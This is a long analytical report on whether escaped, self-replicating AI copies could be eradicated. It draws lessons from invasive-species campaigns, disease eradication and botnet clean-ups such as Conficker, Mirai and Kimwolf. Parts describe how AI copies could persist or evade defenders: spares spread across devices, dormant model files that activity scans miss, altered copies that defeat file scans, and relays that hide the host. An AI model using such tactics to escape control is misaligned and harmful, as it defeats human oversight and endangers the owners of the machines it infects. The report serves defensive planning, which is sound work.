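A small population can still die out by chance when defenders remove copies more slowly than the copies multiply. The probability that a single copy and all its descendants disappear is the removal rate divided by the growth rate, r ÷ g. With growth of 0.231 a day and removal of 0.10 a day, this is about 43 percent. For ten independent copies, it is 0.43 to the tenth power, or roughly 1 in 4,000. Weak defences therefore have a fair chance of ending an outbreak that has just begun, but that chance almost disappears after a few doublings.

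A model split across many devices, like the one that Zhou and Freeman ran on television boxes, could be an exception to the rule that one copy is enough. Nobody has tested whether such a population has a minimum size, so what follows is inference. Suppose that a model needs 20 boxes, each holding a different piece, and has no spares. If each box is online 95 percent of the time, all 20 are online together only about 36 percent of the time (0.95^20). The population would spread slowly, and defenders could stop it by disconnecting one box.

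However, the model could escape this minimum fairly easily. With two boxes for every piece, or 40 in all, it could run about 95 percent of the time. Pieces on disconnected boxes would also remain in storage and could rejoin later, much as seeds in the soil can restore a weed. If even one copy reached a machine powerful enough to hold the whole model, the minimum would fall to one machine. An Allee effect could thus help defenders against a model that is confined to weak devices and whose weights are not available for download elsewhere. Defenders would be unwise to rely on it against the 27-billion-parameter model that installed itself whole on each server.

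### What early discovery is worth

The best records of how size affects eradication come from weeds and other invasive species. In *Turning the Tide* (Veitch and Clout, 2002), a collection on removing invasive species, Rejmánek and Pitcairn analysed 53 weed infestations that California's agriculture department tried to eradicate between 1972 and 2000. Professional teams returned to each site for years and counted an infestation as eradicated only after three consecutive years without the weed.

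| Initial area (hectares) | Eradicated | Still in progress | Average work hours, eradicated | Average work hours, in progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 | 13 | 2 | 63 | 174 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 3 | 4 | 180 | 277 |
| 1.1 to 100 | 5 | 9 | 1,496 | 1,577 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 3 | 10 | 1,845 | 17,194 |
| Over 1,000 | 0 | 4 | none | 42,751 |

At the study's estimate of $96 per work hour, a successful campaign against one of the smallest infestations cost about $6,000. Campaigns against the four largest had cost an average of about $4 million each without success. The three infestations above 100 hectares that were eradicated were smaller than their total area suggests, because the plants were scattered and covered less than one hectare of ground in each case. In every size class with a success, the unfinished campaigns had taken more work than the successful ones, so a lack of effort does not explain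 the failures.

Pluess and colleagues studied 136 campaigns to eradicate invasive insects and other invertebrates, plants and plant diseases, of which 49 percent had succeeded. They tested four factors that experts often name: how quickly authorities reacted, how far the infestation had spread, how well they knew the species, and whether the site was an island. Only the extent of the infestation had a clear effect. Campaigns against widespread infestations were much less likely to succeed, though 32 percent of the national campaigns did.

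One likely reason that reaction time made no difference is that authorities reacted within a year in 74 percent of cases, which left little variation to study. Another is that speed helps mainly by keeping an infestation small, and the analysis already accounted for size separately. A second study, *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns* (Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues, 2012), used 173 campaigns and a different statistical method. It found better odds of success for campaigns that began within four years of discovery and for those that began before the infestation passed a critical size.

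Both studies probably exaggerate the effect of size somewhat, because they counted campaigns still running in December 2009 as failures, and large campaigns take longer. But this bias would have to be very strong to account for the whole pattern, and the Californian data, which show unfinished campaigns separately, show an effect in the same direction.

Attempts to eradicate invasive mammals from islands have a much better record. Spatz, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication*, counted 1,550 attempts on 998 islands, nearly all of them against mammals, and reported a success rate of 88 percent. That rate leaves out 167 cases in which the animals came back, and counting these as failures lowers it to about 78 percent. The reported rate on inhabited islands was 82 percent.

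Size has been less of an obstacle to removing rats from islands. By 2002, teams in New Zealand were removing Norway rats from islands of up to 11,000 hectares, more than a thousand times larger than the first islands they had cleared some 40 years earlier, according to Veitch and Clout. The sea stops most animals from returning, and poison bait can reach every rat. Rats also have no dormant stage, whereas seeds can lie in the soil for years. So even a large infestation can be removed with a good method and a closed border. No comparable barrier keeps AI copies from returning, no method can yet reach every copy, and a stored model file can lie dormant as a seed does.

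The seaweed *Caulerpa taxifolia* allows a direct comparison of early and late action. In 1984 a patch of about one square metre was growing below the Oceanographic Museum in Monaco. Nobody removed it, and by 2000 the seaweed had spread over thousands of hectares of Mediterranean seabed off six countries, far too widely to eradicate. In June 2000 divers found the same seaweed in a lagoon near San Diego. Within weeks, contractors were covering the patches with tarpaulins and pumping chlorine underneath. California declared it eradicated in 2006, after spending about $7 million.

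The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Europeans, because the Californians worked in sheltered water and already knew from the Mediterranean what would happen if they waited. Whoever faces the first outbreak of self-replicating AI will have no such example. Like the authorities around Monaco, they may have to decide whether to take drastic action while the problem still looks too small to justify it.

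An AI outbreak has no obvious equivalent to a hectare, but the number of separate places and authorities involved is probably a better measure of its size than the number of copies. Pluess and colleagues classed an infestation as local if it had a single isolated centre, and as international if several countries had to work together. By that standard, the Palisade chain of four servers would have counted as international. Somewhat encouragingly, their second study found that international campaigns did relatively well in man-made habitats in Europe and the Americas, probably because they benefited from cross-border cooperation.

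### Fast and slow worms

The Slammer worm spread too fast to be discovered early. In its first minute the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, and within ten minutes the worm had infected more than 90 percent of the vulnerable machines, at least 75,000 in all. Many network operators began to block its traffic within an hour, but Moore and colleagues found that this did nothing to limit the spread, because almost every susceptible machine had been infected long before. They concluded that defences against worms of this kind had to be automatic.

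Under the growth formula, a population shrinks only if the average copy survives for less than 1/g, or about 1.44 times the doubling time, so defenders have less time when growth is faster. The table compares Slammer with Code Red, a worm from 2001, and with the AI copies in the worked example. The last column assumes the doubling time stays constant.

| Outbreak | Doubling time | Average survival must be below | Time from 1 copy to 75,000 |
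|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | 12 seconds | about 2 minutes |
| Code Red | 37 minutes | 53 minutes | about 10 hours |
| AI copies (example) | 3 days | 4.3 days | about 7 weeks |

A doubling time of days would give people time to meet, write a patch and contact the owners of infected machines, but some kinds of AI outbreak could grow faster. At the Palisade experiment's pace of 30 to 60 minutes per replication, copies that found new servers without delay could double in number about as fast as Code Red did.

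Slow growth also doesn't help until somebody notices it. In the worked example, the population grows at 0.231 a day before the campaign starts and shrinks at only 0.069 a day afterwards, so each day of delay makes the campaign more than three days longer. A one-week delay makes the population five times larger and adds more than three weeks to the campaign.

Slammer was impossible to miss because it spread so fast that it knocked out cash machines, delayed flights and overloaded networks around the world. Moore and colleagues pointed out that a more sophisticated worm could have stopped sending traffic after ten minutes and lain dormant. People would probably have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and could never have identified many of the infected machines. An AI population that doubled every few days might be quiet from the start, particularly on household devices that nobody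 monitors. A population that doubled every three days would have grown eightfold in the nine days that OpenAI needed to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. If it grew from a single copy and nobody noticed until there were 10,000, it would already have been growing for 40 days.

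## The conditions that let a disease be eradicated

An outbreak that has grown unnoticed for weeks may not be permanent. Smallpox circulated for many centuries before health workers eradicated it. Guinea worm disease has persisted through four decades of work against it, though it now causes only about a dozen human cases a year. Public health specialists have drawn up criteria for judging, before a campaign begins, which diseases can be eradicated.

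### The criteria

The International Task Force for Disease Eradication, a panel that first met in the late 1980s, assessed diseases by the same standards. According to *Evaluation of the International Task Force for Disease Eradication*, it asked whether eradication was scientifically feasible and whether enough people wanted it. The panel considered eradication feasible if the way the disease spread had a weak point, if a practical intervention existed, and if somebody had already eliminated the disease somewhere. By 1993 it had assessed more than 80 diseases and judged six to be eradicable, including polio and Guinea worm disease, though none of the six has been eradicated yet.

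The Dahlem Workshop of 1997 singled out three biological conditions, which Dowdle reports:

- An effective intervention can interrupt transmission.
- A practical test can detect infections that could lead to further transmission.
- The agent needs humans to complete its life cycle. It has no other vertebrate host to persist in and does not multiply in the environment.

These conditions concern logistics as well as biology. A test must be both accurate and simple enough for poorly equipped laboratories, and an intervention that works in a country with good clinics may fail in one without them. The condition about hosts is not absolute, since Dowdle allows that a disease with a separate reservoir might still be eradicated if a campaign can reach that reservoir with an effective intervention.

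The workshop also listed social and political conditions. Governments must stay committed to the end, international donors must commit money at the start, and planners must first test the whole strategy in a limited area. Dowdle warns that a failed campaign loses credibility and health workers' confidence as well as money.

*From cervical cancer elimination to eradication of vaccine-type human papillomavirus* reports that a forum in 2010 reaffirmed and expanded the list. The paper applies the criteria to the types of human papillomavirus, a cancer-causing virus, that vaccines prevent. It finds that these types meet every criterion except those requiring a strategy, an economic case and financing. The vaccines have been on sale since 2006 and the virus is still common, so a disease can meet the biological conditions for years without coming close to eradication.

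### Smallpox

Smallpox met the biological conditions unusually well. *Use of ‘eradication’ in HIV cure-related research* attributes its eradication to a vaccine that gave lifelong immunity, the absence of animal hosts, symptoms that made cases easy to identify, and strong political will. "Lifelong" somewhat overstates the immunity, which weakened over the years, but one vaccination protected people for much longer than a local outbreak lasted.

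The vaccine also suited the places where the disease survived. Liquid vaccine spoiled within days in tropical heat, but freeze-dried vaccine kept its strength for about a month at 37 °C, so vaccinators could carry it to villages without refrigeration. From the late 1960s they used a forked needle that needed only a quarter of the usual dose and took very little time to learn.

The World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), first resolved to eradicate smallpox in 1959 (*Challenges to global measles eradication*). The plan was to vaccinate at least 80 percent of the population in every affected country. That is the threshold for an R0 of 5 if people mix at random, but unvaccinated people often live close together. Smallpox persisted in crowded parts of India even where vaccinators had reported reaching the target.

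In December 1966 a team in eastern Nigeria, led by the American doctor William Foege, did not have enough vaccine for everyone. It used missionaries' radios to find out which villages had cases, then vaccinated people in and around those villages. Smallpox disappeared from the region within about six months, although vaccinators had reached fewer than half of its people.

This method, ring vaccination, relied on particular features of the disease. People with smallpox rarely infected anyone before they fell visibly ill, about two weeks after they had caught it. Most were then too sick to travel and infected mainly their families and visitors, so health workers could list the likely next cases by name. The vaccine usually worked even a few days after exposure, so a team that arrived soon after the first rash could protect these people before they fell ill and infected others. To find outbreaks,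 searchers showed villagers a picture of the rash, and survivors' scars revealed unreported outbreaks.

The smallpox campaign had little money until 1967, when WHO gave it a budget of its own. The Soviet Union, which had proposed the campaign, donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and the United States paid for much of the work in West Africa, although the two countries were Cold War rivals. From 1967 onwards the campaign cost about $300 million, and the affected countries paid roughly two-thirds of that.

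### Rinderpest

*Schistosomiasis Elimination* notes that people have eradicated only one other infection, rinderpest. This cattle virus, related to measles, could kill most of a herd, and an epidemic in the 1890s destroyed the cattle of much of Africa and caused famine. By the 1960s the British veterinarian Walter Plowright had developed a cheap vaccine that protected cattle for life with one injection. Around 1990 researchers produced a version that lasted about a month without refrigeration, and local herders learned to give it in areas that vets could not reach.

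Rinderpest infected buffalo, giraffes and wildebeest as well as cattle, but wild herds did not sustain the virus for long by themselves. Wildebeest on the Serengeti plains in East Africa had been catching it from nearby cattle, so when vets vaccinated the cattle, the disease disappeared from the unvaccinated wildebeest by the early 1960s.

Between 1962 and 1976 African governments vaccinated cattle across much of the continent and reduced rinderpest to a few remote pockets. They then relaxed their efforts, and in the early 1980s epidemics spread from these pockets across Africa again. The final campaign, which the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization began in 1994, therefore concentrated on finding the places where the virus persisted. As the campaign progressed, governments stopped routine vaccination because vaccinated cattle have the same antibodies as recovered cattle, which would have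 made surviving virus harder to find with blood tests. Vets recorded the last known outbreak in Kenya in 2001, and international agencies declared rinderpest eradicated in 2011.

### Guinea worm and its other hosts

People catch Guinea worm mainly by drinking water that contains tiny water fleas infected with the worm's larvae. About a year later, a worm up to a metre long emerges through a painful blister, often on the leg. Sufferers tend to cool the burning skin in a pond, where the worm releases new larvae.

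Guinea worm disease has no vaccine or medicine, according to the Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low* (2026), so the campaign works to stop transmission through water. Villagers filter their drinking water, health workers treat ponds with a chemical that kills the water fleas that carry the larvae, and volunteers keep anyone with an emerging worm out of the water. These measures reduced human cases from an estimated 3.5 million in 1986 to 15 in 2024, according to Hopkins, Weiss and colleagues in *Progress Toward Eradication of Dracunculiasis (Guinea Worm Disease)*.

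In 2012 Chad discovered dogs infected with Guinea worm, according to the Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Wrap-Up #323* (2025). Dogs eat raw fish scraps, which can carry larvae, and they can't be persuaded to stay out of ponds. The table gives the latest full-year counts. The 2024 figures come from Hopkins and colleagues, and the 2025 figures come from the Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Wrap-Up #330* (2026).

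| Country | People, 2024 | People, 2025 | Animals, 2024 | Animals, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameroon | 0 | 0 | 310 | 445 |
| Chad | 9 | 4 | 281 | 146 |
| Angola | 0 | 0 | 39 | 70 |
| Mali | 0 | 0 | 28 | 17 |
| South Sudan | 6 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Ethiopia | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 10 | 664 | 684 |

The ten human cases of Guinea worm disease in 2025 were the fewest ever recorded, but there had already been only 13 to 15 in each of the previous three years. Dogs made up 91 percent of the infected animals. The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Wrap-Up #331* (2026) reports that worms from humans, dogs and cats on the border between Chad and Cameroon form a single genetic population. A campaign that cleared only the human infections would therefore leave infected animals as a source of new human cases. WHO changed its eradication criteria in 2023 to require three years without adult female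 worms in animals as well as people.

The news from 2026 is mixed. The six countries had found only one human case by late May, and Cameroon counted 88 infected animals from January to April, down from 250 in the same months of 2025. But in Moyen-Chari, a province of Chad, animal infections fell from 873 in 2019 to 26 in 2025, then reached 32 in 2026 by November, according to Alwihda Info's *Tchad : ver de Guinée au Moyen-Chari* (2026).

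Dowdle's exception for reservoirs within reach probably applies to the dogs. Chad almost halved its animal infections in 2025, when villagers tethered dogs in 777 high-risk villages and health workers treated the water in 638. Wild animals are harder to protect. Hopkins and colleagues think baboons are sustaining the worm in Ethiopia, and South Sudan has found it in wildcats and other small carnivores. The Carter Center argues that the carnivores from which worms emerge live mostly near people, so safer disposal of fish waste and treatment of nearby water could still protect these animals. WHO admits in its own review, *Dracunculiasis eradication* (2026), that the target "still feels some distance away".

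When the task force judged Guinea worm eradicable, it relied on what people then knew about the worm's hosts. Health workers had been fighting the disease for 26 years before they found that dogs also carried the worm. An early judgement about escaped AI could be wrong in the same way if copies turned out to run on a kind of machine that nobody had thought to check.

### Yaws and infections without symptoms

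Yaws is a bacterial disease of the skin and bones that spreads by touch, mostly among children. One injection of penicillin cures it. Between 1952 and 1964, WHO and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, treated about 50 million people in 46 countries, and cases fell by roughly 95 percent. Governments then left the remaining cases to ordinary clinics, and the disease returned in many places.

The biological obstacle to eradicating yaws is latent infection. After the first sores heal, the bacteria can stay in the body for years without symptoms and then cause new, infectious sores. Surveys have often found several latent infections for every visible case. Health workers who found only the visibly ill would therefore miss most of the people who might spread yaws later, whereas with smallpox they found nearly everyone who could spread the disease this way.

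One remedy is to treat everybody, whether or not they seem ill. In 2013, health workers on Lihir, an island in Papua New Guinea, gave 84 percent of the population a single dose of an antibiotic against yaws, and afterwards treated the cases they found and those people's contacts. The share of people with active yaws fell from 1.8 percent to 0.1 percent in 18 months, but had risen to 0.4 percent by 42 months after the mass treatment. Much of the remaining disease was in people who had missed the mass treatment, and a few late cases were caused by bacteria resistant to the drug.

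WHO still aims to eradicate both yaws and Guinea worm by 2030, according to KBC's *WHO warns funding cuts threaten gains against neglected tropical diseases*. In a November 2026 report, WHO acknowledged that yaws is off track and that resources for neglected tropical diseases are 30 percent below their level before the COVID-19 pandemic. Money is particularly important late in a campaign because costs rise as cases become rare and each place needs its own approach, according to *NTD Diagnostics for Disease Elimination*.

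### The criteria applied to escaped AI

Nobody has had to remove an escaped AI population, so the last column of this table is inferred from tests of replicating models and from what is known about computers.

| Condition | Smallpox | Guinea worm | Escaped AI copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective intervention | One vaccine against every strain | Water filters, pond treatment and tethering; no vaccine | Patches, each for one flaw; disconnecting or wiping machines |
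| Visible symptom | Rash, before most transmission | Emerging worm, about a year after infection | Heavy processor use and large transfers, if somebody monitors the machine |
| Test for hidden infection | Hardly needed | None in routine use; field trials in dogs | Scans for known model files, which altered or encrypted copies could evade |
| Single host | Humans | Humans, dogs, cats and some wild animals | No; any machine with enough memory and processing power |
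| Success in a limited area first | Many countries | Most affected countries | None yet |
| Political and financial support | Strong from 1967 | Long-lasting | Untested |

A patch protects less well than a vaccine because it closes only one route into a machine, whereas the smallpox vaccine prepared the body against the virus however it arrived. Suppose a worm can use three flaws, each present on 40 percent of machines, independently of the others. The worm can then enter 78 percent of all machines (1 − 0.6³). If owners patched one flaw everywhere, the worm could still enter 64 percent. That would reduce R from an initial 5 to only about 4.1, and patching a second flaw everywhere would reduce it to about 2.6. To bring R below 1, owners would also have to patch the third flaw on most of the machines that had it, and by then the worm might be able to use a fourth.

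A closer equivalent to a vaccine would block a step that every copy of an escaped AI must take after entering a machine. For example, an unfamiliar model cannot start on a machine that runs only programs from an approved list, whichever flaw let it in. Many companies already protect some computers this way. The protection is weaker than immunity because an intruder with full control of a machine may be able to change the list.

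Ring vaccination has a closer counterpart. Defenders who find an infected machine may be able to tell from its logs which other machines it contacted, and could patch or disconnect those first. This would work best against a worm that spreads through stolen passwords and would do little against one that picks addresses at random, as Slammer did. Health workers also had about two weeks between one round of smallpox cases and the next, whereas the models in the Palisade experiment took an hour or less to make each copy. Defenders would have more time if the copies were confined to slow devices such as television boxes.

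A model file stored on a machine but not running is like a latent yaws infection. It uses no processing power and sends no traffic, so a search for suspicious activity would miss it. Defenders could respond as health workers did on Lihir and treat every machine of a certain type without first checking which were infected. A manufacturer might do this with an automatic update that deletes the model. The main remaining threat would then be machines that missed the update and copies that had changed too much for it to detect.

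Software can also change hosts far more easily than a disease can. A virus usually needs mutations to spread well in a new species, and smallpox never established itself in animals. Programmers write software to run on many kinds of machine, and Anthropic's tests showed that an AI model can do some of this work itself. If defenders secured one kind of machine, copies of the model might move to another within days.

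But a threat with several hosts may have only one reservoir, as the Serengeti wildebeest showed. In the Toronto and Cambridge experiment, the infected machines without graphics processors depended on those that held the model, much as infection in the wildebeest depended on cattle. If small models became able to replicate on household devices without outside help, those devices would be a second reservoir, like Chad's dogs, and could restart the outbreak after defenders had cleaned every server.

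A trial in a limited area is the condition that AI defenders could most easily start to meet. Researchers could repeat the Toronto and Cambridge experiment with a team of defenders and measure how quickly the team found copies, how many it missed and whether the worm came back. Success in one small network would not prove that anyone could clear the internet, just as eliminating a disease in one country does not prove that it can be eradicated worldwide. Failure would be more informative, because defenders who could not clear a few dozen machines under their own control would be unlikely to clear millions that belonged to other people.

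## Unrepaired machines and the long life of old worms

Machines that belong to other people are hard to clean even when a free patch exists. Several worms have survived for years after patches became available, and researchers have measured how slowly the infected machines disappear.

### Why machines stay infected

An infected computer usually keeps working, so its owner has no reason to look for a problem. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often switch off automatic updates because they fear an update will disable their software, as Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten note in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015). Other machines have nobody looking after them, such as a computer inside factory equipment whose installer left long ago, or a server still running after its company closed. The makers of many cheap devices never write patches for them.

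Reinfection also keeps a worm alive. Somebody may plug an infected USB drive into a cleaned machine. An administrator may restore the machine from an image (a stored copy of its whole disk) made before the patch, which brings the flaw back. The Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, noted that several organisations had cleaned machines of the Conficker worm and then found them infected again after a restart.

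### Conficker

On 23 October 2008, Microsoft published a patch for the flaw that Conficker would later exploit. Microsoft released it outside its usual monthly schedule because it saw that a worm could use the flaw to spread. Conficker appeared on 21 November. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history that the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned, cites an estimate that 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009.

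By then the patch was no longer enough to stop the worm, because a second version, released in late December, also spread through USB drives and shared folders with weak passwords. The worm switched off Windows updates and blocked the websites of security companies, so an infected machine could not easily download a fix.

Conficker's command channel was unusually hard to cut. Every day, each infected machine calculated a list of 250 random-looking domain names and tried to contact them for new instructions. The worm's creators needed to register only one of these names to reach the machines, so defenders had to block all of them. Researchers worked out how the worm produced its lists and began to buy the names in advance. According to CircleID (2009), registering up to 500 names a day would have cost thousands of dollars daily for the foreseeable future.

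In early 2009 Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the organisations that administer domain names formed the Conficker Working Group to block the domain names the worm generated. Conficker's creators responded with a version that would generate 50,000 names a day from 1 April, spread over 110 top-level domains (endings such as .com or .org). Investigators discovered this version on 4 March, according to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009), so the group had four weeks to persuade registries around the world to cooperate.

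It largely succeeded, but two small mistakes by the defenders in March let the worm's creators reach part of the botnet, and nearly a million machines received the new version. This version could also take updates directly from other infected machines, so blocking domain names could no longer stop every update. In April the creators used it to install a program that sold fake antivirus software for $50 to $100, and close to a million people paid. Police in several countries arrested members of the ring behind the fraud in 2011.

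The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members of the working group. Nearly all of them thought the working group had succeeded in keeping the botnet's creators from controlling it. The working group considered not cleaning the infected machines its biggest failure, though some members doubted that complete cleaning had ever been realistic.

### Six years of cleaning up

Defenders also pointed many of the blocked domain names at a sinkhole, a server that records every infected machine that contacts it. Asghari and colleagues used the sinkhole's logs from February 2009 to September 2014 to measure how fast 62 countries got rid of Conficker. The worm's creators had abandoned it early on, so nobody was working against the defenders, and the decline depended mainly on how fast people cleaned or replaced their machines.

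In a typical country, Conficker infections kept rising until late 2010, about two years after the patch and well over a year after the working group had cut most infected machines off from the worm's creators. The worm could keep spreading because it needed no instructions to do so. Asghari and colleagues think infections peaked when the worm ran out of vulnerable machines.

Infections then fell by a roughly constant share each year. The median across countries was 37 percent, with about 23 percent in the slowest and more than 50 in the fastest. Nearly a million machines were still infected six years after defenders set up the sinkhole. DomainTools, a company that tracks internet domains, reported more than 700,000 infected addresses still active nearly seven years after the worm first appeared.

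A population that shrinks by 37 percent a year halves about every 18 months and takes about 30 years to fall from a million to one. The actual decline may be slower, because the machines that remain longest are probably the most neglected. In many countries, Conficker declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, which it mostly ran on. Owners of infected machines were apparently less likely than other users of those systems to replace their machines.

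Asghari and colleagues set out to test national clean-up centres, which countries such as Germany, Japan and Australia had created to help internet providers warn infected customers. The centres had no visible effect on how fast infections grew, how high they peaked or how fast they declined. For the rate of decline, the p-value was 0.54, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time if the centres had no effect. The sample included fewer than ten countries with centres, so the test could have missed a modest benefit, but it would probably have detected a large one.

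The providers may not have acted on the warnings, because Conficker no longer seemed dangerous once defenders had cut it off. Two North American providers did inform their customers, but they told the researchers that some ignored repeated notices and others caught the worm again soon after cleaning their machines.

National conditions mattered more than the centres. A country's level of digital development and its rate of unlicensed software together explained 78 percent of the variation in peak infection levels among users of vulnerable Windows versions. Asghari and colleagues therefore recommend making security updates automatic by default, including on unlicensed copies. Finland had run a notification system since 2005 and had kept its infection rates low for years, so a long-term effort may achieve more than centres that open in the middle of an outbreak.

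Ignoring an inactive worm can also be a mistake, because the flaw that let it in may let in others. About 15 percent of the internet addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in logs of Conficker infections. Machines that changed addresses may have inflated this overlap, but a stricter day-by-day comparison still found 6 percent. Defenders preparing for a self-replicating AI could use such logs to find some of the machines it would probably infect first.

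### PlugX and cleaning without the owner

PlugX is a spying program that the hacking group Mustang Panda used against governments, companies and Chinese dissidents. The US Justice Department says the Chinese government paid the group to develop one version of it. The program could copy itself to USB drives, and it kept spreading this way after its operators stopped using the server that controlled it.

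In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia took over that server's IP address and turned it into a sinkhole. Sekoia counted between 90,000 and 100,000 different IP addresses connecting each day, and about 2.5 million over six months.

PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself. According to Courthouse News, French police controlled the server by July 2024 and could send this command to infected machines. The FBI tested the command to make sure it did no other harm, and from August 2024 obtained nine warrants to use it in the United States. By the time the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, the operation had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 US computers and networks. The owners typically did not know their computers were infected, and the FBI informed them afterwards through their internet providers.

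A parallel campaign in ten other countries sent 59,475 cleaning commands to 5,539 addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation*. Together, the two efforts covered about a tenth as many machines or addresses as contacted Sekoia's server on an ordinary day. Deleting malware remotely from private computers requires legal authority in each country, and a command sent over the internet cannot reach a computer that is switched off or an infected USB drive that is unplugged.

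Where it was lawful, this method avoided the main obstacle to cleaning up Conficker, because it did not depend on the infected machines' owners. But it only worked on a program that would delete itself on command from whoever held one internet address. An escaped AI might have no such command, and a criminal who deliberately released an AI would be unlikely to include one.

### Devices that nobody can patch

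Unlike computers, many cheap connected devices do not receive updates, and their owners can do little about it. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, told Scripps News that the only way to patch a typical home router is to throw it away and buy another.

Mirai, which appeared in 2016, infects cameras, routers and similar devices, often by trying their default passwords. Its source code soon became public, and other criminals have kept building new variants from it. Poireault (2026), in *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies*, describes one that researchers discovered ten years after the original. Removing the first Mirai from every device would not have prevented these later outbreaks, because the devices would still have been vulnerable and anyone could get the code.

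Kimwolf, a newer botnet, has been active since at least August 2025 and has infected more than two million Android devices, most of them unofficial television boxes (*The Hacker News' Kimwolf Android Botnet Infects Over 2 Million Devices via Exposed ADB*, 2026). About two-thirds of the devices had a maintenance connection that was open by default and needed no password. Many also came from the factory with software that rents out the owner's internet connection to strangers. Krebs on Security's *Who Benefited from the Aisuru and Kimwolf Botnets?* (2026) reports that Kimwolf targeted this software on more than a thousand television box models.

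Researchers saw these two million devices use about 12 million internet addresses a week, so counts of addresses, such as Sekoia's total for PlugX, can greatly exceed the number of infected machines.

In March 2026 authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany seized servers and domains belonging to Kimwolf and three other botnets, which together had infected more than three million devices. In May Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man from Ottawa whom they suspected of running Kimwolf. But court records indicated that the botnet was running again after the seizure, according to CyberMaterial. Bada (2026) reports in *Boîtiers Android TV* that a new version had been running since February and looked up its instructions on Ethereum, a public ledger that no single company or government can shut down.

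Later in 2026, Google and several partners dismantled a botnet of more than 1.3 million television boxes that already contained malware when people bought them, Krebs on Security reported. A factory reset may not remove such malware, because it restores the software that came with the box. Techzine's *Kimwolf botnet affects 2 million Android devices* advises owners of boxes infected with Kimwolf to wipe or destroy them, but few are likely to do so while the television still works.

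### A trial of quarantine

An internet provider can put more pressure on owners by cutting off their connection until they act than by sending a warning. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, tested this with a European provider with several million customers. They randomly assigned 123 customers with Mirai infections to quarantine, an email or no notice for 14 days. Customers in quarantine could reach only 41 approved websites, including webmail and online banking, and saw a page explaining how to remove the infection.

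The table shows the results of the randomised trial and those for the same provider's infected business customers, who were not in the trial and received no notice.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Business customers, no notice | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

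Quarantine helped, while email made no measurable difference. The groups were small, but the difference between quarantine and no notice was statistically significant (p = 0.036). Many customers succeeded without understanding the problem, for instance by running antivirus software on a computer when the infected device was a camera.

Mirai stays in a device's working memory and disappears when somebody switches the device off, which probably explains the high cure rate without any notice. Businesses may have done worse because they leave more equipment running. An AI copy would probably keep its weights in permanent storage and survive a restart, so the 74 percent rate is a poor guide to how many AI infections would clear up on their own.

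Çetin and colleagues had expected many devices to catch Mirai again, since a restart leaves the flaw in place. In their laboratory, devices were reinfected within minutes. Yet of the 97 customers the provider had quarantined before the trial, only 5 had another infection in the following five months. The researchers considered several explanations and found none satisfactory.

Detection was a more serious limitation than the cure rate. The provider acted only on daily reports from the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit organisation that tracks infected machines. On a given day, these reports listed about a tenth of the infected addresses that the researchers' own sensors detected. If each infected machine had a 10 percent chance of appearing in the reports each day, it would take ten days on average to appear. To stop the growth of AI copies that doubled every three days, defenders would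 have to remove each copy within 4.3 days on average, so even perfect quarantine would start too late.

Better detection could solve this problem for Mirai, because it constantly scans the internet for new devices to infect and its scanning traffic has a recognisable signature. An AI worm could be harder to notice.

Providers also have little reason to pay for quarantine. They pay for the calls from disconnected customers, while most of the benefit goes to the people the botnet would have attacked. But about 88 percent of the Mirai infections that Çetin and colleagues observed worldwide were on home broadband networks. Governments could therefore speed up much of the cleanup by requiring or paying a limited number of broadband companies to quarantine infected customers.

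### Hosts and relays

A device that a worm can infect may still be unable to run an AI model. Even when heavily compressed to half a byte per parameter, a model with 9 billion parameters takes up about 4.5 gigabytes. The cameras and routers that Mirai infects usually have far less memory, as did most computers when Conficker first spread. Many of the newer computers that PlugX infected could probably hold such a model and run it slowly.

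Television boxes like those in Kimwolf are a borderline case. Zhou and Freeman ran a model across 15 such boxes, which cost about $55 each, and it produced well under one word per second. They based their estimate of how far an AI worm could spread on Kimwolf. They call the estimate rough because it relies on one type of device and one botnet, according to AFP's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026).

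Almost any of these machines could act as a relay, passing traffic between an AI copy and the rest of the internet, because a relay needs only a small program. Kimwolf's operators already sell this service to other criminals. Relays make the machine hosting the copy harder to find, since an investigator who traces an attack may get no further than somebody's television box. As with the Toronto and Cambridge worm, defenders would do better to remove the hosts than the relays, although the relays would stay infected and a new copy might use them.

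Anthropic suggests that internet providers could look for hosts by watching for multi-gigabyte downloads to streaming boxes. Size alone would be a poor signal, because streaming video for an evening can use as much data as downloading a small model. Large transfers from one household's box to another's would be more suspicious.

Schneier argues that a runaway AI could be stopped because it runs on equipment that uses electricity: "Turn the power off and it goes away." This is true of any single machine, including every computer infected with Conficker, but the difficulty with Conficker was finding the owners and giving them a reason to act. An AI outbreak that caused obvious damage would give owners and providers a stronger reason than an inactive worm did, but one that only used spare processing power at night might not.

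Replacing old machines would also affect escaped AI differently from Conficker, which slowly declined as people moved to newer versions of Windows without the flaw. New household devices tend to have more memory and faster processors, and developers are making capable models smaller. An owner who replaces an infected television box with a more powerful one removes one copy, but if the new box is just as insecure, it could host a better model than the old one. Britain now bans default passwords on new connected devices, which should make replacements safer there, but the ban doesn't cover boxes people already own.

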